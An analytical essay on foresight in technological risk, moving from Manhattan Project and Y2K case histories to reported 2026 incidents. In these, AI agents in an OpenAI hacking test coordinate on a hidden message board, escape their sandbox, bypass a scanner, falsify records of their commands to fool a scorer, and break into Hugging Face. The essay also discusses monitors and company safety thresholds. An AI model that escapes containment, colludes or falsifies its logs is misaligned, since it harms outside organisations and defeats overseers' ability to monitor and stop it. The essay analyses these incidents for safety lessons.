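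The Wright brothers made between 100 and 200 small steel models for their wind tunnel, according to NASA, and studied about 30 of them in detail, changing one feature at a time. They could now discover a bad design without wrecking a glider or injuring the pilot. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with a machine based on the new data. Theory also worked well once they had corrected the measurements behind it. They designed the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane entirely by calculation, and these turned 66% of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

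But the Wright brothers couldn't learn how to steer from the wind tunnel. They tilted one wing more steeply than the other to make it rise, which worked when they flew the glider as a kite. In free flight the steeper wing met more resistance, slowed down and sank, so the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed fin at the back made this worse, and they took some time to find the remedy, a movable rudder that worked together with the wings. Even after their first powered flights in December 1903, the aeroplane sometimes tipped over sideways while circling, and they didn't fully fix this until September 1905.

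The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* credits the Wright brothers' survival to a deliberate strategy. They flew low, over soft sand, and learned to control a glider before they added an engine. Wilbur reasoned that a machine the pilot could control would come down slowly if its engine failed. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley prioritized engine power, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac River. But the Wrights' caution didn't make flying safe. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and airlines needed decades to bring their accident rates down.

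Testing in stages also worked because the faults of a badly balanced glider appear within seconds. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines by putting their bare hands in the beam. They felt nothing at the time, but many eventually had to have their hands amputated. Starting small would have done little to protect them unless somebody had also watched for harm that took years to appear.

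### Calculating whether the atmosphere would burn

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough heat to fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Physicists on the Manhattan Project couldn't test this fear in stages, because if Teller was right, the first failure would kill everyone.

The physicists compared how fast the fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the release was faster than the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic calculation the physicists assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction. Even under that assumption, the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it.

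Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations on whether a nuclear bomb could set the planet on fire in a 1946 report, whose abstract appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At extremely high temperatures, energy losses were only slightly larger than gains, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce those temperatures. Another process would then drain away still more energy. Although the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs, the scientists still wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

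AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gives two accounts of how likely Manhattan Project physicists thought it was that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, had told her he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible.

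Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. A probability that small also assumes that the calculation behind it is correct. If one careful calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a mistake is more than 300 times as likely as a three-in-a-million event. Most mistakes wouldn't mean that the atmosphere could burn, but three in a million is too precise a figure for a risk nobody could test. Bethe's confidence had a better basis, because the physicists had exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked data and still found that the fire would go out.

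### Criticality accidents and Castle Bravo

Two scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, died from a danger they understood very well. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close he could bring it to a self-sustaining chain reaction. He dropped a brick on top, received a massive dose of radiation and died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

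The laboratory lacked a safe way to do the experiment, though any physicist in the room could have predicted what would happen if the shell closed. After Slotin's death, it stopped assembling fissile material by hand and had operators control the work from about a quarter of a mile away. It knew enough to do this in 1945, but one earlier death and some new safety rules had not changed how people worked.

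On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb whose yield its designers had underestimated, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, they expected five to six megatons, and the bomb produced 15. That was above even the top of the predicted range, which Nuclear Weapon Archive gives as four to eight megatons.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected one of them, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that they thought the other form, lithium-7, would do nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7, which also produced tritium. The range of four to eight megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions the designers had included, but not for a reaction they had left out.

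Nielsen contrasts this error with the correct calculation about the atmosphere, which he is glad the physicists got right. The difference may be more than luck, because they assumed the worst about unmeasured reactions in the atmosphere but used their best guess for Bravo. Only 40% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. A very crude upper limit would have assumed that the rest behaved the same way, giving 2.5 times as much useful lithium and, in proportion, a yield of 15 megatons. This matches the actual yield exactly only by coincidence, because much of the energy came from uranium in the bomb, but even such a rough limit would have warned the people planning the test.

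Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls. The yield was only part of the explanation, since the wind forecast had worsened in the hours before the test. The evacuation of Rongelap, one of the worst-affected atolls, began two days after the explosion. A larger exclusion zone and ships waiting to collect the islanders would have reduced the harm even if nobody had known about the lithium. The United States enlarged the zone for the later tests in the series.

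### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and persuaded him to stop. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to pause certain experiments. According to AI Impacts, biologists kept to the pause, although some disagreed with it. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could resume under strict rules, but that the most dangerous experiments should not.

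The biologists couldn't calculate the risk as the physicists had, because they had no theory to predict whether a foreign gene would make a harmless bacterium dangerous. They did know how microbes get out of laboratories. The guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976 therefore required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Some experiments could be done on an ordinary bench, while others needed a sealed laboratory, a weakened strain of bacteria, or both.

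One class of weakened bacteria had to be weak enough that no more than one in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A spill of ten billion would then leave at most about 100 that could. The sealed laboratory and the weakened bacteria each gave protection if the other failed, so biologists could work safely without knowing which experiment, if any, would produce something harmful.

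They then tested some of the fears directly. NIH researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the result. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause epidemics. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times in later years. These controls did not become entrenched, although controls easily can, and Parson's proposals for early regulation carry that risk. One reason may be that thousands of biologists had a strong interest in getting rid of the controls and could produce the evidence to justify it.

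On one reading of this history, the biologists overestimated the danger. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 request for a pause and later became one of its best-known critics. The rules also made some useful work harder. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment. Its rivals at the company Genentech succeeded first by building the insulin gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines restricted much less.

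On the other reading, the biologists were wise to be cautious with so little evidence. In 2007 Berg accepted that they had overestimated the risks, but said they had no data and that it was "sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he recalled that the committee had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero.

Both readings can be right, since a precaution can be reasonable when adopted and unnecessary in hindsight. The pause lasted about seven months and was reversible, whereas an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall. That makes the pause easier to defend than the stricter rules still in force two years later, when biologists had more evidence. The later safety record doesn't settle the question, because it fits either reading.

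Asilomar's success was also narrower than its reputation. The participants concentrated on accidents and largely set aside biological weapons. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding money, so companies that didn't take federal grants followed them voluntarily. Regulating a technology that many people could use without public funding would have been much harder.

### The year 2000 computer problem

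Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program written this way would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might calculate that a loan made in 1999 had been running for minus 99 years, and a hospital's might get a patient's age wrong.

The Year 2000 problem was close to an ideal case for all four questions of foresight. Programmers knew that the fault existed, when most of it would take effect, what form it would take, and how to repair it. They could change the stored years to four digits, or have the program read low two-digit years, such as 00 to 29, as 2000 to 2029. They could test a repair by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system. Some failures also came early enough to serve as warnings. In the 1990s, for example, shops' card machines rejected cards that expired in 2000.

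Programmers still didn't know which programs contained the fault or how much damage it would do. Organisations had to search through millions of lines of old code, often without help from the people who had written it. Many engineers also worried about chips inside lifts, pipelines and power stations, but most of those chips turned out not to use calendar dates in any way that mattered. Common estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion.

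The Y2K bug caused very little trouble on 1 January 2000. A ground station for American spy satellites couldn't process images for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and about 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome before anyone noticed in May. The Sheffield case showed that the bug could do serious harm, and that a computer that gives a believable wrong answer can be more dangerous than one that stops working.

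Italy, Russia and South Korea started work on the Y2K bug late or spent much less on it than the United States and Britain, and they too had few serious failures. Small businesses and schools that did little also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) cited these cases to argue that much of the spending elsewhere had been unnecessary. He thought many organisations should have repaired their most important systems and waited to see whether the others failed.

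Defenders of the spending reply that the countries that spent less also relied less on computers, especially on old custom-built programs. Those countries also benefited because large software companies repaired their products for customers everywhere, and organisations that started late could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Some failures also probably went unreported, since companies are reluctant to publicise their computer errors.

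The small businesses are stronger evidence for Quiggin's argument than the foreign countries, because they operated in the same economy as the organisations that spent heavily. But they mostly used standard software that a supplier had already repaired, so their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a bank that left its own thirty-year-old programs unrepaired.

Both sides may be partly right. Suppose that repairing a program costs £10,000 and that an unrepaired program has a 10% chance of failing. If a payroll failure would cost £5 million, the expected loss is £500,000, so the repair is well worth its cost. If a failure in the canteen's ordering system would cost £20,000, the expected loss is only £2,000, so it is cheaper to wait. Organisations that treated every system like payroll wasted money, but that doesn't mean they should have left the payroll system unrepaired.

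### The preparedness paradox

The year 2000 problem is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks like wasted effort because the harm never appears. Voters who see the bill but no disaster may conclude that the experts exaggerated. A minister who then cuts the budget can look sensible for years, as an Ontario minister could while the province's stockpile of masks expired. The paradox also affects judgements of Asilomar, because nobody can see any outbreak that containment may have prevented.

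Even given the paradox, a quiet year doesn't prove that the spending worked. A fire service that sold charms against fire could also point to the houses that hadn't burned. Judging whether the prevention mattered requires other evidence, such as what happened to similar organisations that did nothing, or how many dangerous faults the repair teams found and what damage each would have caused.

The second kind of evidence is usually easier to collect, if teams keep records while they work. If a bank could show that 40 of its programs had failed when testers set the clock to 2000, it would have a strong answer to critics. Tests can also find faults that nobody was looking for. In June 1999, Los Angeles cut the power at a sewage plant to rehearse for the new year. A gate closed unexpectedly, and millions of gallons of sewage spilled into a park. The fault was unrelated to dates and would have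 caused the same trouble in an ordinary power cut.

### What case histories can establish

Histories can show how something happened, so that people can look for the same mechanisms in a new technology. The wind tunnel helped the Wrights because it let them make mistakes without serious consequences, and the Bravo designers underestimated the yield because they had left out a reaction. But four histories can't show how often careful calculations are right or how often early caution is unnecessary, because historians write about cases that ended memorably. The choice of cases also affects how wise early caution looks. Nielsen lists asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs as inventions that were meant to help people and did great harm, and a section about those four inventions would make early caution look much wiser than Asilomar does.

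Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge earlier decisions. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along. If a microbe had escaped from a laboratory in 1977, people would probably remember the 1976 guidelines as too weak. The memories of those who developed the technologies aren't a reliable guide either. Compton's limit comes from a magazine article published 14 years after the first test, and Bethe's denial came 17 years after the article. The Wrights wrote in 1908 that they had cast aside all existing data, although their wind tunnel tests had largely confirmed Lilienthal's tables.

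With those cautions, foresight worked well in these histories under three conditions. It helped when people knew the mechanism of harm, as programmers did with two-digit years. It also helped when people could use physics to calculate a worst case. The atmosphere calculation was convincing because it didn't need an accurate value for how readily nitrogen fuses. Finally, a fixed date helped because organisations knew when the repairs had to be ready and managers could not easily postpone them.

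None of these conditions was enough by itself. Slotin knew the mechanism but died because he used a screwdriver for a job that needed a machine. The Bravo designers could calculate the physics but left out part of it. The biologists of 1974 had no confirmed mechanism, no way to calculate the risk and no date, so they relied on containment and relaxed it as results came in. They only had to foresee how a dangerous microbe might escape, which was much easier than predicting which experiment would create one.

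## What AI incidents show about how much can be known in advance

AI companies contain risky experiments much as biologists did after Asilomar. To test whether a model can break into computers, they run it in a sandbox, an isolated group of virtual computers that should not be able to reach the internet. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task by themselves, got out of a sandbox at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, so we can compare what people knew before the attack with what surprised them.

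### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping hackers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, also took part.

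OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Customers were largely unaffected. Schneier (2026) quotes, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this kind of test.

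| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
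| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

### The warnings OpenAI had

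OpenAI had already seen another model ignore its instructions. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that staff were trying out in-house. They told it to post some results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another case it deliberately bypassed a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private answers.

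OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. The post doesn't identify this model as the one that led the attack, but it shows that OpenAI had relevant experience and a relevant tool by early July.

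OpenAI did not use that tool where it turned out to matter most. In its first public admission, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left these safeguards off during ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove a filter that refuses hacking requests, but a weaker one for going without a monitor, which could have alerted staff without changing any agent's score.

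Staff also had more specific warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June responders followed an alert to ExploitGym and found agents using the message board and moving through the network, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July another group of responders found that agents had given themselves administrator access to a shared service for installing software. The responders removed the exposed passwords, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. When the tests restarted, agents found a different route to the internet within about a day.

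OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Colleagues in the same company knew about it and had about six weeks to tell them. The warning from Davis-Besse had similarly failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the test's 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later counted 198 that none of its models had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks had also prompted the first attempts to get out, in May. OpenAI could have given agents an acceptable way to give up without having to predict what they would do otherwise.

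These warnings look clearer now than they did then, as Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight would suggest. A test in which agents are told to hack software will set off alarms even when it goes well, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that weren't followed by an escape. Letting the test continue on 27 June was an understandable mistake if one alert in 500 preceded a real escape, but a bad decision if one in five did.

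### What surprised the investigators

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three outside investigators, lists five things she had been very wrong about when she started. She had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several helpers. She thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group, or to put so much effort into altering records of what they had done.

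Cotra studies AI risk professionally, and OpenAI had already announced the attack when she formed these expectations. If she could not work out what form the attack took from the first public accounts, a forecaster in 2025 would have had very little chance of predicting it. Her list is one person's recollection, though, and some people at OpenAI had seen part of this behaviour in May.

She was wrong about the agents' goal as well. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the code, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the program. OpenAI's version of it made no such check. To predict the attack in detail,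 someone would have had to foresee that hundreds of agents would act on a false assumption about how OpenAI was scoring them.

OpenAI has since described the agents' motives in similar terms and corrected other parts of its first account. On 21 July it said that a "pre-release" model had been involved, but a week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Officials who respond to an AI incident in its first week may be working from an account that is wrong about both the system and its goal.

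The methods were less surprising. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and independence were new, but recommends familiar precautions such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and limiting what each password gives access to. OpenAI's own report also advises organisations to keep these protections, but to stop assuming that any one of them will hold.

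### How quickly people noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, although it took place mostly over a weekend. Its security system uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from the daily noise, and several signals together revealed the break-in. OpenAI took longer to notice that its own agents had got out. Its next alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained access to the internet and six days after the attack ended.

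OpenAI discovered partly by chance that it was responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident because both had kept records that could be compared.

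The agents moved so fast that responders had little time to act. At Hugging Face they went from running code on one server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and by 14:43 agents had begun reading 956 stored passwords and other secrets in the company's own systems. Responders started stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. A delay of a few hours mattered a great deal here, though it hardly matters in an epidemic.

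### Tools for working out what had happened

The investigations depended on logs that both companies had been keeping before the attack. The companies did not need to predict this attack to decide that logs would be useful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, when this would usually take days. The outside investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

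But Hugging Face had overlooked the possibility that commercial AI models would refuse to help it investigate an attack. When its staff sent the attack records to these models, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the company had tried several models. It eventually used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company.

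Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company had a good idea of what was coming but didn't know that part of its response would fail, like the London hospitals that had generators but no stored diesel. A rehearsal using realistic attack records would probably have revealed the problem, but a tabletop exercise in which someone just announces that "we analyse the logs" would have missed it. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

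Logs may also become less reliable as agents improve. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. The examples were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring program, not human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and scoring programs ultimately use. This could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the outside investigators received, but other companies should check which kind of log they keep.

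### Similar incidents at other companies

After the attack, other companies disclosed failures in their own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google disclosed a test incident in September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

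OpenAI could not have prevented Anthropic's earliest case by sharing what it knew, because OpenAI's own agents didn't leave their first message until May. Anthropic could have warned OpenAI only if someone at Anthropic had noticed the problem before July. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, so it may have found them by going back through old records, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

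The value of sharing a lesson also depends on how broadly it applies. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the software service about the flaw its agents had used, but the agents soon found another. A list of known flaws might have delayed a similar escape by only a day or so. The broader lesson that persistent agents with an impossible task will look for a way out would have applied to every company running such tests.

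Yet OpenAI had already learned a similar lesson from its long-running model and did not apply it to ExploitGym. Other companies could have neglected it too, as Air France neglected British Airways' advice on Concorde. Sharing the lesson early would probably have prevented some of the later incidents, but only if each company, or outside inspectors like those in the American nuclear industry, had then checked the company's tests.

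Detection was much slower in an incident involving Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme, which mainly covers older people. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, but nobody discovered this until August, at least six weeks later. The government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. Better monitoring could have led to an earlier discovery. To shorten the delay that followed, a rule setting a deadline for telling the affected organisation would have been more useful than a forecast or another monitor, because somebody already knew about the access.

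### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected computers. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

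OpenAI shut down the research model and put two separate layers of network controls around its riskiest tests. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and began work on clearer rules about who can stop a test. On 27 June staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now the monitor is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

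Under that rule, OpenAI would have paused the tests on 19 July by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before agents began reading the stored secrets. The company also makes the larger claim that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then studied the attack closely and adjusted its methods to recognise such behaviour, so the monitor may do less well with something new. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June had come two weeks before the attack.

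A further incident on 20 September tested some of these changes. During a training run, an agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

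If the reported times are accurate, the time OpenAI took to notice an escape fell from 11 days in July to minutes in September, and the time from alert to shutdown fell from about five and a half hours to two. Two hours is still twice what the new rule allows. In its August report, OpenAI had said it was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answered an alert. The September incident suggests that this was more urgent than speeding up detection.

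Two months was quick compared with the British government's response after Exercise Cygnus, but slow compared with the less than three hours agents had needed to reach OpenAI's stored secrets in July. OpenAI also kept training powerful models while it made the changes. It seems to have decided that this was too risky, because after the September escape it said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. One escape with apparently minor consequences can't show how often the new controls work.

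### Who wrote the record

Much of this history comes from the companies that had the incidents. Wijk and colleagues provided a limited outside check. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that they knew while drafting that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

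Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. The account of what staff saw in May and why they let the test continue in June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is more believable because it includes several admissions that embarrass the company, but outsiders can't tell what it omits.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents in tests, but made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If the numbers are right, other companies could study at most about a third of the cases. As with the airlines, the missing cases might be especially useful if their causes differed from those of the public ones.

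The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper outside investigations into whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that these could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum version of the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary. Investigators would need these powers before an incident, because logs can disappear and a company under investigation has little reason to grant access or independence afterwards.

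### Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack

Some evidence suggests that people had foreseen the danger and lacked only the tools to prevent it. OpenAI built the sandbox because it thought agents might go where they shouldn't, and its researchers had spent a decade studying how AI systems cheat to get higher scores. Schneier compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment went wrong. California's attorney general argues that the threat was predictable and that OpenAI ignored warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

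People had good reason to expect that an agent would eventually get out of a test and do damage, but they did not know when or what form it would take. There is little sign that anyone had predicted 1,200 agents organising themselves on a hidden message board to learn about a scoring rule that didn't exist.

The most important precautions depended little on the form the attack took. OpenAI would very probably have prevented it, whether it involved one agent or 1,000, by removing the shared software service from the sandbox or by stopping the tests when agents first got online. Removing the service would have made some tests harder to run, since agents used it to install the programs they needed. OpenAI removed it from that research environment after the attack.

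But a lack of tools doesn't fully explain the failure either. OpenAI had a monitor that raised an alert two weeks before the attack, and people who could have stopped the test. By late May it also had direct experience of agents communicating and going online without permission, so it no longer needed a forecast to know this could happen. It lacked a reliable way to pass that experience on to the people in charge, and a rule requiring them to stop.

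Knowing more about the form would have helped most on 5 July. The responders treated the problem as a break-in through a software flaw, and fixed the flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even the later attack at first looked to the company like mainly a security issue. If the responders had understood that agents were passing their discoveries to one another, they would have had good reason to expect another escape and to keep the tests switched off until they knew why the agents were trying to get out.

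## Plans and exercises for AI emergencies

When OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym test in June 2026, no rule required them to stop the test. Such a rule can come from an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure once someone observes a specified capability or danger. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its security as soon as tests show that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

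### Replacing a date with a threshold

The promise applies whether the company's models reach that ability in 2027 or 2035, so the company doesn't have to predict the date, which technology forecasters have often got wrong. But the company still has to choose the right threshold, find a test that reliably shows when a model has crossed it, and have the response ready in time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. The company first planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level originally considered, didn't call for those safeguards and should only prompt more tests.

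A threshold for AI that automates AI research has been harder still to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026. One version requires AI to double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make researchers far more productive but the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress have run out.

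Setting thresholds also means predicting what form the harm will take. In February 2026 Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its policy, which had listed them as under assessment but never as a formal category. In the following months, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations during tests. The damage was far from catastrophic, so leaving hacking off a list of catastrophic risks may still be right, but a company can easily face a danger that none of its thresholds cover.

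Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections the model will then need. It also says that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model hides an ability, the company won't know that its promise applies.

The response also takes time to prepare, so the company has to act well before the danger arrives, as the fire service did in ordering its special agent. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and better security takes a year to install, the threshold has to be an eighth of the dangerous level. Whoever sets the threshold therefore still has to forecast how fast the models will improve.

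### How Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was to pause development if its models were about to reach the next level of danger before the company had adequate protections. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. A board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

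*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's two main reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic paused while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. This second problem affects any company that writes its own commitments, tests its own models and pays for the response.

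The old promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a later version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause.

Under the current policy, which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

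These conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether they are met. They also leave out the case where a rival is close behind and has weak protections, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to keep going. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It paused some of its riskier training in August, which shows that a company can pause without a binding promise. But without such a promise, outsiders have less basis for holding the company accountable.

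In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. It also kept its existing protections. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the revision at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without becoming more open.

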